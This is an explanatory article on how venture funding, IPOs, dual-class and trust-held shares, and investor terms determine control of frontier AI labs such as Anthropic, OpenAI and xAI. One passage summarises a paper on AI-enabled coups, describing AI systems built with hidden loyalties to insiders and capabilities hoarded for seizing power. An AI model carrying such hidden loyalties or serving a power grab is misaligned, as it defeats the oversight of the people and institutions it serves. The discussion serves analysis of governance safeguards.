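# How venture capital, private equity and debt shape control of frontier AI labs

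## Ownership, votes and control in a company that builds frontier AI

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a unit of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Training takes huge amounts of computing hardware and electricity, and the labs pay for much of it with outside money. SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's lab xAI in February 2026, raised $75 billion that June in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, announced on 20 November that it had closed an IPO of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has filed confidentially for its own IPO, with a valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it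 filed confidential IPO*.

People who supply money on this scale usually expect a say in how a company uses it, but many of those funding the frontier labs have accepted very little. Understanding how that is possible requires knowing what a share is and which decisions its owner can vote on.

### Shareholders, directors and managers

Shareholders own a company. They elect a board of directors, the board hires and dismisses the chief executive, and the chief executive and other managers run the business. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, shareholders vote on the election of directors, changes to the company's charter, mergers, and the sale of substantially all its assets. The board and the managers it appoints decide everything else, so a shareholder who dislikes a decision generally has to replace the people who made it.

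Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. The legal form therefore allows directors to turn down a profit but does little to make them do so.

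### What the providers of money buy

A share normally carries both cash-flow rights, which are a claim on profits and on the proceeds if someone buys the company, and voting rights, which are the power to elect directors and approve major changes. The two don't have to be proportional, and much of the financing of AI labs separates them.

Founders and staff usually hold common shares, while investors in a private company usually hold preferred shares, which pay out first in a sale. If an investor pays $100 million for 20% of a company that later sells for $200 million, preferred shares can let the investor recover the full $100 million before common shareholders receive anything. A 20% stake in common shares would bring in $40 million at most. Preferred shares often also carry contractual rights, such as a veto over certain decisions, and holders can usually convert them into common shares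 when the company does well.

Shares are equity, so their owners have no promise of repayment and receive what is left after everyone else is paid. Debt entitles a lender to interest and repayment by a set date. Lenders usually have no vote, but they can demand payment or seize assets if the borrower breaks the terms. A convertible note starts as a loan and turns into shares on agreed terms. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic at the IPO, and converting all its notes would raise that to 23.6%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

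Three kinds of professional investor come up repeatedly. Venture capital funds buy minority stakes in young companies, expecting most of these investments to do poorly and a few to earn enough to make up for them. Private equity funds typically buy whole established companies, often with borrowed money that the company itself must repay. Private credit funds, which are not banks, lend directly to companies.

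### What control of a lab means

A few decisions matter most at an AI lab: who is chief executive, when a training run starts, whether a finished model is released to the public, which safety rules apply to it, and where the model weights go. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

The board chooses the chief executive. Managers ordinarily decide on training runs, releases and safety rules, though the board can reserve these decisions for itself or overrule the managers. Shareholders don't vote on any of these matters. A shareholder with 51% of the votes who wanted to hold back a model would have to elect new directors, who would then instruct or replace the chief executive, and the model could be released before they did so.

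Selling a model's weights outright might count as a sale of substantially all the company's assets, which in Delaware needs a shareholder vote, while a non-exclusive licence would probably need only a manager's signature. An engineer with the right access could copy the weights without anyone's authority, so someone with no legal control over them can still have physical control, which is rarely true of a factory.

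### Four sources of control

Votes are the most familiar source of control. This control depends on a shareholder's percentage of the votes, which can differ greatly from their percentage of the profits. Amazon and Google together owned 28% of Anthropic at its listing, but Lichtenberg notes that all of it was non-voting stock. Musk held 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX before its IPO, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

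Someone can have the right to appoint directors without having any other vote. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial interest in the company elect a majority of the board through a share that has no claim on profits. Whoever elects the majority can change the chief executive, and through that person nearly everything else, without owning the company in the ordinary sense.

A company's contracts still bind it when its board changes. Under agreements that Lichtenberg describes, Anthropic must spend a minimum of about $121.3 billion at Google by July 2033 and $110 billion at Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Neither contract forbids Anthropic to pause a training run, but it would still have to make the payments during a pause, which makes a long one harder for any future leadership to afford.

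People and firms that a company cannot do without also have informal leverage over it, whether or not they have votes. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing AI. Suppliers can have leverage without owning shares. SpaceX, which owns a frontier lab itself, provides Anthropic with computing power under a contract that Axios put at $1.25 billion a month. Staff have leverage too, and their pressure helped persuade OpenAI's nonprofit board to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, days after dismissing him.

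Informal leverage is hard to measure because a supplier that can do serious damage may never have to threaten it. The leverage is also limited when the supplier owns shares in the lab. Amazon's and Google's Anthropic shares were worth about $308 billion at the IPO price, so either company would reduce the value of its own stake by withholding chips Anthropic needed.

### An example of dilution

Dilution is the fall in an owner's percentage stake when a company issues new shares to someone else. Suppose a lab has 1,600 shares, each with one vote. The founder owns 960 (60%) and the staff own 640 (40%).

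The lab needs money, so it sells 400 new shares to a venture fund. There are now 2,000 shares, of which the fund owns 20% and the founder's 960 make up 48%. A year later the lab sells 500 more to a cloud company. There are now 2,500 shares, of which the cloud company owns 20%, the fund 16%, the staff 25.6% and the founder 38.4%. Each round multiplied the founder's percentage by 0.8, and 60% × 0.8 × 0.8 = 38.4%.

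The founder has sold no shares and may well be richer. If the lab was worth $100 million after the venture fund's purchase and $500 million after the cloud company's, the founder's stake rose from $48 million to $192 million. But the founder's share of the votes fell from 60%, enough to settle any ordinary vote alone, to 38.4%. If everyone votes, the founder now needs the support of any one of the staff, the fund or the cloud company to win.

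Now suppose that the cloud company negotiated a protective provision, which is a right to veto specified actions, including a sale of the lab. With 20% of the votes, it can block a sale that the holders of the other 80% want. But the provision only lets it block the specified actions, so it still cannot force a sale, choose the chief executive or delay a model.

Suppose instead that the founder holds one extra share with no claim on profits and 50.1% of all votes. The ordinary shares carry the remaining 49.9%, of which the founder has 19.2 percentage points, for a total of 69.3%. The fund and the cloud company together have a claim on 36% of the profits but hold 18% of the votes. However many ordinary shares the lab issued, the founder would never drop below 50.1%.

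A special share can also work against a founder. If an outside trustee holds one that elects three of the five directors, those directors can remove the founder as chief executive even if the founder wins every general shareholder vote.

### Pressure from investors, and power without a check

Who ought to have the deciding vote depends on which of two dangers looks worse, and the remedies for them pull in opposite directions.

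One danger is that investors push a lab to take risks. An investor can lose no more than the sum invested, while the possible gain has no ceiling, and harm to outsiders doesn't affect the investor's return unless a court or regulator intervenes. Releasing a model with a small chance of seriously harming strangers and a good chance of earning large revenue can therefore look worthwhile to an investor. Delay looks expensive, particularly to a venture fund that has promised to return its backers' money within about ten years. Managers whom investors can remove will understand these incentives without being told.

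One reply is that a catastrophe would wipe out the lab's shares and also damage the other holdings of investors whose money is spread across the whole economy. This seems right for a large pension fund, but is less convincing for a venture fund with one enormous winner in its portfolio.

Taking away investors' votes does not entirely remove their pressure on a lab, because a lab that needs more money must still please those who have it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, even though the buyers of its shares could not outvote the founders. This is one commentator's reading of a document that lawyers write largely to a formula, so it is weak evidence. The commentary's figures are more useful. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised, $131 billion still on hand, and roughly $800 billion in commitments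 to buy computing power. That much cash lets Anthropic ignore an impatient investor for some time, but its commitments are about six times as large, so it cannot ignore all its investors indefinitely unless its revenue covers the difference.

The opposite danger is that a few insiders whom no one can remove gain extreme power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) sets out the starkest version. In the past, anyone seizing a state needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems become able to do their work, that check disappears. The paper describes three ways a coup could then happen. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Insiders could build hidden loyalties into systems that armies and governments later adopt. Or a handful of people could keep to themselves the AI capabilities most useful for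 a coup, such as strategic planning and cyberattack. The heads of frontier labs are obvious candidates to lead a coup because they would have the strongest systems first, but the argument also covers heads of state and generals. It does not depend on anyone planning a coup now.

Shareholder votes would probably not help much against the worst cases. A pension fund has no means of detecting a hidden loyalty in a model, and a shareholder meeting takes weeks to call. Davidson and colleagues mostly propose other kinds of safeguards, including audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to the strongest systems. But audits only help if someone acts on the findings, and an employee who finds something alarming is in a better position if there is a body that can dismiss the chief executive.

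*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but also concentrates authority in a small group. One compromise is to give the power of removal to people with no financial stake, such as trustees or a nonprofit board. This would address both concerns if those people were independent, well informed and willing to use the power. Mowshowitz doubts it would work at Anthropic because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

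Altman has argued that AI should be broadly distributed, not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). He published the argument alongside the news of OpenAI's IPO filing, but selling shares to the public would do little for that aim by itself, because a listing spreads the profits while the charter determines who holds the votes.

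### Who owns the main labs

Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Together they own about 1.7 billion, fewer than Amazon's 1.94 billion, and these shares would not give them control without their special share. Musk now controls xAI through SpaceX, where shares with ten votes each let him elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI's percentages below date from its restructuring in October 2025, and later fundraising has probably lowered them.

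| Lab | Main owners | Who has the deciding vote | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% (both non-voting); co-founders, staff, other investors | Co-founders on general matters; trustees elect most directors | Listed November 2026 |
| xAI | SpaceX | Musk | SpaceX listed June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26%; staff, SoftBank, other investors | The foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors | Confidential IPO filing, June 2026 |
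| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025 | Unit of a listed company |
| Meta's AI labs | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025 | Unit of a listed company |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, its founder, and associates (2025) | Liang | Private in 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Founders and venture investors, with Alibaba among the backers (2025) | Not public in 2025 | Private in 2025 |
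| Alibaba's Qwen team | Alibaba | A partnership of senior managers nominates most of Alibaba's directors | Unit of a listed company |

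## Share classes that give founders and trustees the deciding vote

Some founders, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, own a small part of their company but can outvote all other shareholders, usually because the company has two classes of shares. Both classes have the same claim on profits, but the shares sold to the public carry one vote each and those the founders keep carry ten. SpaceX has a version of this. Anthropic has gone further, with five classes of shares and a founders' vote that does not depend on how much of the company the founders own.

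### How ten votes a share add up

If some of a company's shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one, the holders of the ten-vote shares need only about 9.1% of the equity for a majority of the votes. When the ten-vote shares are a fraction x of all shares, they carry 10x/(10x + 1 − x), or 10x/(1 + 9x), of the votes. This exceeds 1/2 when x exceeds 1/11.

Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder owns 10 that carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, with 10% of the equity. If the company sells 20 new one-vote shares, the founder's share of the votes drops to 47.6%. A ten-vote class therefore slows the dilution of a founder's votes but doesn't stop it. Giving the founder's shares more votes lowers the equity needed for a majority, which is just over 1/(k + 1) with k votes per share, or about 4.8% when k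 is 20.

### SpaceX: ten votes, most of the board and fewer lawsuits

Under the share structure SpaceX described in its May 2026 registration statement, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Holders of both classes vote together on most matters, but Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board.

Solving the formula for x shows that Musk needed at least 36% of the shares to hold 85.1% of the votes before the IPO, and more if other people owned Class B shares or some of his were Class A. Selling Class A shares to the public barely reduces such a holder's percentage of the votes. For example, if the IPO's buyers received 5% of all the shares, Musk's votes would have fallen only to about 84%.

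The second rule would matter more if Musk sold many of his shares. Under the ordinary formula, a founder whose stake falls below 1/11 can lose control of the board. At SpaceX, Musk elects most of the directors as long as he holds more than half of the Class B votes, however small that class becomes. If Class B shrank to 4% of the equity, he could choose the board majority with slightly more than 2% of the equity, although those shares would carry only about 15% of the general vote.

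Shareholders who can't win a vote can normally still sue, but SpaceX has made that harder too. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* describes a new framework that steers shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court and to arbitration, where a private arbitrator replaces the judge. The framework also bars class actions, which let thousands of small investors share the cost of one case. No court has tested it yet. Lawyers told Law360 that investors would certainly challenge it, and that it could backfire by leaving SpaceX with an impractical number of separate arbitrations. If it survives, pursuing a good claim may cost a small shareholder more than the claim could recover.

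### Anthropic's five classes

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* first made public the plan to change that. By September, the company was asking shareholders to approve the new structure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir is a data-analysis company whose founders also hold a special class of shares. The registration statement Anthropic filed in October sets out five classes of shares.

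| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | One per share on general matters, 49.9% of the total between them |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose |
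| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Class N is for strategic investors, which are also suppliers, customers or competitors of the lab. (At OpenAI, Class N refers to the shares through which its nonprofit appoints directors.) If Amazon sold its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares and gain votes. Those votes would come out of the 49.9%, so they would dilute the votes of the other Class A holders but not those of the founders.

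The IPO filing warned buyers that Class A holders generally cannot affect any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote", as Lichtenberg reported.

### When the founders disagree or leave

A limited liability company, the Founder LLC, holds the Class F share. Its seven members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of them can settle a general shareholder vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Ben Mann has also worked at Anthropic since its founding, and the company says it is still fair to call him a co-founder. But he is not in the LLC and has no say in its vote, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

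If the founders cannot form a majority, Class F's 50.1% of the vote splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 70% of Class A votes go against a proposal, 70% of Class F votes do too, so the result is the same as if Class F did not exist. Seven people voting yes or no will always produce a majority, so a deadlock requires someone to abstain or leave. Six members could split three to three, and the ordinary shareholders would then decide.

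A founder can lose membership of the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report. The limit on selling appears to be loose, since Lichtenberg says founders keep their say even after giving away 98% of their shares.

The Class F share expires if membership stays below three for 90 days. When there are exactly three members, any two can direct the 50.1%.

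It is hard to predict how long this will take, because the founders can name successors. Dina reports that each founder may draw up a confidential, ranked list of them. Ya Libnan counts both founders and successors towards the minimum of three, whereas Lichtenberg mentions only founders. If successors count, the class could outlast all seven founders, and the public would not know in advance who would inherit control of it.

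Once Class F is gone, Anthropic's directors will sit in three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* and a Reuters report. In any one year, shareholders will be able to replace only some of the directors they elect. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this system in favour of annual elections.

### Two per cent of the shares, 50.1% of the votes

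The co-founders' 1.68 billion Class A shares are either 9.9% or 12.6% of Anthropic, depending on which published figures are used to calculate the total number of shares. The lower percentage is based on the 846.8 million Class N shares that Anthropic has put into its own Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg gives these as about 5% of the company, which implies about 16.9 billion shares in all. The higher percentage is based on Amazon's 1.94 billion shares, which were 14.6% of the company at the IPO, implying a total of only 13.3 billion. The larger total probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those due when Amazon's notes convert.

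Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the IPO price of $83, the pledged equity is worth about $112 billion. After giving it away, the seven founders would together own about 336 million shares, or 2.0% of the company using the larger share total and 2.5% using the smaller. They would still have 50.1% of the general vote, plus any votes from their remaining Class A shares.

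An ordinary ten-vote class would not have allowed this. If the founders held 10% of the equity in ten-vote shares and every other share had one vote, they would have 52.6% of the votes. After giving away 80% of their shares, they would have 2% of the equity and 16.9% of the votes. Class F lets them give away that much without losing control. If they gave away 98% of their shares, the limit Lichtenberg describes, they would still have 50.1% of the votes with about 0.2% of the company.

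Founders who keep only a fifth of their shares have less to gain personally from a risky release, which reassures people worried about greed. They also have less to lose from a bad decision than the people whose money they manage, which is the standard complaint against dual-class shares. That complaint has limited force at Anthropic, because a fifth of one founder's stake was still worth about $4 billion at the IPO price.

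### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The founders' 50.1% lets them choose only three of Anthropic's seven directors. Holders of Class F and Class A shares elect those three, and the founders' Class F shares outvote the Class A shares. Two of the three are Dario and Daniela Amodei. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect the other four, a majority, through the trust's Class T share.

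Anthropic created the Class T share in 2023, at the end of a funding round. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the share was meant to give directors the incentives to balance profit against the public benefit when the consequences would reach far beyond the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust electing one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic met fundraising targets. The trust is legally a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a stated aim. Unlike most trusts, it has no named beneficiaries with their own reasons to complain if the trustees do badly.

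Four of the five trustee seats were filled at the time of the October filing. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

According to Popular AI, the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors. They are also entitled to advance notice of certain major actions. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, under the company's certificate of incorporation, these actions include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. A trustee who objected would have to persuade the directors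 to stop the transfer.

The trust's majority is also narrow. If the three founder-elected directors opposed removing Dario Amodei as chief executive, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for it, and one dissent or vacancy among them would keep him in office. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's four seats in May 2026, and the trustees had still not replaced him in early October. For about five months, the board had three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others. The charter at the time let the chief executive break most ties, according to loops. The October filing entitles the trust to a majority of the "authorized" seats, which can include vacant ones.

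The trust's power is meant to keep the board independent of Anthropic's leaders. It also makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq doesn't require controlled companies to have an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the company's leaders and the chair of its board, on its nominating committee.

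### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's strength depends on how hard it is to abolish, and the rules for doing so have been unclear from the start. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, drew on a copy of the charter from the State of Delaware and reported that changing the trust's powers through the charter required a vote reaching a set threshold. The post counted it slightly in Anthropic's favour that the charter contained nothing worse, but its earlier concerns remained.

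By the autumn of 2026, the charter no longer let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required a supermajority of several classes and the trust's consent. loops concluded that any means of dissolving the trust had to be in its trust agreement. That agreement was not public in early October, and neither was the voting agreement, which might commit the trust to appointing directors in a certain way. The post called on Anthropic to publish both, since the company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity. The request is reasonable because an outsider cannot judge how independent the trustees are without knowing who can dismiss them.

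Some critics of mission-controlled companies liked that investors could overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) described a paper that argued Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. On this view, people who guard a company's mission need to answer to someone, just as managers do, and a high threshold lets investors act against trustees who have failed badly without giving investors everyday control.

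On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees acting together are best placed to overrule the trust after the IPO. Employees would probably take part through Class E shares, whose votes cover what the filing calls certain limited matters. Outside investors can't reach even a bare majority of the general vote without Class F, so any override that depended on that vote would also need the founders' support.

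This protects the trust from shareholders who want faster profits, but much less in a dispute with the founders, when an independent body would be most useful. If the trustees' directors dismissed a popular chief executive, the employees would have to choose whether to help reverse the decision. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice in 2023, without any formal vote, and backed Sam Altman. More of Anthropic's employees may well side with the trustees on a question of safety. But many of them also own shares, and a founder they have worked under for years could persuade them more easily than a trustee they have never met.

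Mowshowitz has a different objection. In his reading, the founders will run Anthropic for as long as Class F lasts and the trust will run it afterwards, but the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A good governance body checks that a company is honest and well managed, but a safety body would also need to recognise when a model is too dangerous to train or release, and be ready to act on that even if the company would lose a great deal.

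Anthropic says the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four made a career as an AI safety researcher. In October, the directors the trust had appointed to Anthropic's board were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

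These directors can pay for technical advice, and they have the nerve and the experience of large organisations needed to dismiss a chief executive. Narasimhan has run a company whose products can kill people and need approval before they go on sale. The harder problem is getting independent information. If a dangerous result first appears inside the lab, a board without its own experts will probably hear about it from the managers whose decisions it is supposed to check.

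### How common dual-class shares are, and how they perform

Anthropic's structure is unusual, but founder control is now common among technology companies. Lichtenberg reports data on American IPOs since 1980 collected by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public had more than one class of stock. So did 41% of all companies that listed that year, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

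Large investors have campaigned against dual-class shares for years, but the returns provide little support for their case. Over their first three years on the market, dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points.

The share classes shouldn't be credited with all of that gap. Founders can usually insist on extra votes only when investors are very eager to buy, so the companies with dual-class shares were probably more promising to begin with. Average IPO returns also depend heavily on a few very large winners. And three years is too short to test the usual worry about permanent control, which is that a founder who was right at 35 will be wrong at 60 and still be impossible to remove.

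Ritter's data on shareholder returns count against the claim that investors who buy shares with weak votes generally get a bad deal. They have no bearing on whether founder control makes a company more careful, because the harms a frontier lab might cause would fall mostly on people other than its shareholders.

### The argument over insulation

Anthropic defends its structure by pointing to revenue it has given up. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was particularly strong at cybersecurity, and it has chosen not to build image and video generators, to keep computing power for research and safety. Ya Libnan reports both examples, along with the filing's warning that the company's governance may lead to decisions that lower the value of Class A shares. A fund that bought a large stake could not elect directors to pursue those revenues.

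But both decisions came before Class F existed. At that time, investors in preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, and the founders had no special vote. So Anthropic gave up revenue both times without the protection that these examples are supposed to justify. A defender of Class F could answer that the early investors chose Anthropic knowing what its leaders wanted, whereas anyone can buy a listed share, including funds that specialise in pushing companies to raise profits. That seems right to me, but it means Class F is a precaution against a threat Anthropic had not yet faced.

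Shareholders sometimes want less risk than the founder does. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Ya Libnan recounts that the company had spent years resisting activist shareholders who raised the issue at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat them every time, though nobody can know whether they would have won under one share, one vote.

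Zuckerberg controls Meta alone, whereas Anthropic's Class F shares need four of the seven founders to agree, and the trust elects most of the board. This also separates Anthropic from SpaceX. How much the difference matters depends on how independently the founders think. They left OpenAI as a group in 2020, some have known each other for more than a decade, and two are brother and sister. Their unity has probably helped the company, but it makes them less likely to split four to three on a serious question than seven unconnected people would be.

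Founders with a secure majority still face competition. Mowshowitz reads the filing's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without such self-improvement. Even founders who can ignore every shareholder have to keep customers and pay for computing power, and both give them reasons to hurry.

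### An early test: the pretraining delay

On 30 November 2026, ten days after the IPO closed, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei said the delay was to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted it. Many investors might have been expected to dislike the delay.

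Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continues.

A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and would take most such measures only when the whole industry did. The delay counts against a strict version of that reading, since Anthropic acted without waiting for its competitors. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of a six-week delay.

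The episode is a weak test of the share structure. Managers ordinarily decide when a training run starts, so Amodei could have ordered the same delay at a company with one class of shares. Class F would have made a difference only if shareholders had otherwise been ready to replace the board over the delay, and six weeks was unlikely to provoke a revolt in a company that had just raised tens of billions of dollars. The chief executive also ordered the delay himself, so it did not show whether the trust's directors could impose one on him.

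A harder case would be a year's delay while a rival pulled ahead and payments for computing power kept falling due. A release that the founders wanted but the trust's four directors voted to stop would be harder still, because employees might have to choose between the founders and the directors.

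## What investors get, and do not get, in a large venture round

Founders and investors usually settle control of a lab during private funding rounds, years before its IPO. In each round, a lead investor agrees the price and terms with the company, and the other investors mostly accept them. The paperwork is fairly standard. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026, Arizona State Law Journal) cites a finding that 85% of startup charters filed in 2022 followed a model from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American industry's trade body. NVCA (2025) also publishes a model investors' rights agreement, a separate contract between the company and its investors.

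### What the standard terms allow

The preferred shares that investors buy usually vote alongside the common shares, and the lead investor in a major round normally gets a board seat. According to Weiss, founders start with full control, then share the board equally with investors, often with a tie-breaking director whom both sides accept, and in later rounds investors may gain a majority. An investor majority could dismiss a lab's chief executive or stop a release. A single investor director has full access to the board's papers but can only try to persuade the other directors.

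Smaller investors may get an observer, who attends board meetings without a vote. Microsoft had one at OpenAI until 2024.

Protective provisions usually let preferred shareholders veto a sale of the company, new shares that rank ahead of theirs, charter changes that hurt them, and borrowing above a set limit. They don't normally cover model releases or safety rules. They can still affect a training run, because a lab that has to issue new shares or take out a large loan to pay for it may need the investors' consent. An investor can also use a veto selfishly. In Weiss's example, a fund blocks a well-priced round because it wants to lead the round itself.

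Information rights typically entitle larger investors to regular accounts and a budget. These help a fund value its stake but contain little about whether a model is dangerous. An investor would normally learn of alarming safety test results only from a director or the managers.

Drag-along rights let a specified majority force the remaining shareholders to join a sale, so that a few small holders cannot hold it up. It matters whose approval triggers these rights, because a sale can repay the investors in full and leave the founders with nothing.

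### Who gains from a cheap sale

Suppose founders and staff own 60% of a lab in common shares. An early fund paid $100 million for preferred shares that now make up 20% of the company. A late fund paid $1 billion for the other 20%, which valued the lab at $5 billion. In a sale, each fund can either take back its investment or convert to common shares and receive part of the proceeds in proportion to its stake. The late fund's claim ranks first. Weiss describes this kind of preference, which returns the original investment once and nothing more, as the market standard.

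| Sale price | Late fund | Early fund | Founders and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $1.1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | $0 |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $250 million | $750 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |

At $2 billion, the late fund keeps its $1 billion preference because converting would bring it only $400 million. The early fund converts. Its 20% stake is a quarter of the shares the late fund doesn't hold, so it receives a quarter of the remaining $1 billion, or $250 million.

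The late fund receives the same $1 billion at any sale price between $1 billion and $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to hold out for a higher price within that range. If drag-along needed only the preferred shareholders' approval, the two funds could force a sale at $1.1 billion and recover all their money while the founders and staff got nothing. Founders therefore try to require their own approval as well.

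The preference also affects how much risk each owner wants to take. If a buyer offers $2 billion, the owners can accept or carry on, with some chance of selling for $10 billion later and otherwise ending up with nothing. The late fund would get $1 billion from the sale now or $2 billion from the later one, so it does better on average by carrying on only if the chance of the later sale is above 50%. The founders and staff would get $0.75 billion now or $6 billion later, so their threshold is 12.5%, as is the early fund's. For all the owners together, the threshold is 20%.

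If *p* is 30%, carrying on is worth $3 billion on average, but the late fund still wants to sell. If *p* is 15%, carrying on is worth $1.5 billion on average, but the founders still prefer it to a sale. At a frontier lab, carrying on might mean gambling on a rushed release, so giving founders a veto over a sale doesn't necessarily make the lab more cautious.

### Founders' vetoes and Murati's board vote

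Founders of the most sought-after AI companies now get much better terms. *When Everyone Wants In*, a May 2026 account by the law firm Goodwin, describes founders asking for several protections at once, and in earlier rounds than before. These include ten votes per share, a majority of the board, and vetoes attached to common stock. The vetoes can cover acquisitions, future fundraising, changes of direction, and the hiring and firing of executives.

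A founder who uses one of these vetoes acts as a shareholder rather than a director, which Goodwin notes reduces the legal risk. Directors owe duties to the company and all its shareholders, but shareholders can generally vote in their own interest. The board protections don't require continued service, so they can also outlast the founder's job.

Investors' own vetoes have narrowed, and some now apply only if a sale would return less than a set multiple of the money invested. In the example above, a threshold of one times the investment would let the late fund veto a sale only below $1 billion. With a threshold of two times, it could veto any sale below $10 billion. The lower threshold protects the fund's capital but gives it no say over whether a successful lab is sold, or to whom.

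Goodwin stresses that these terms appear in only a small part of the market. Other deals still usually have standard terms, including investor-friendly vetoes, though founders and their lawyers may cite the famous deals as precedents.

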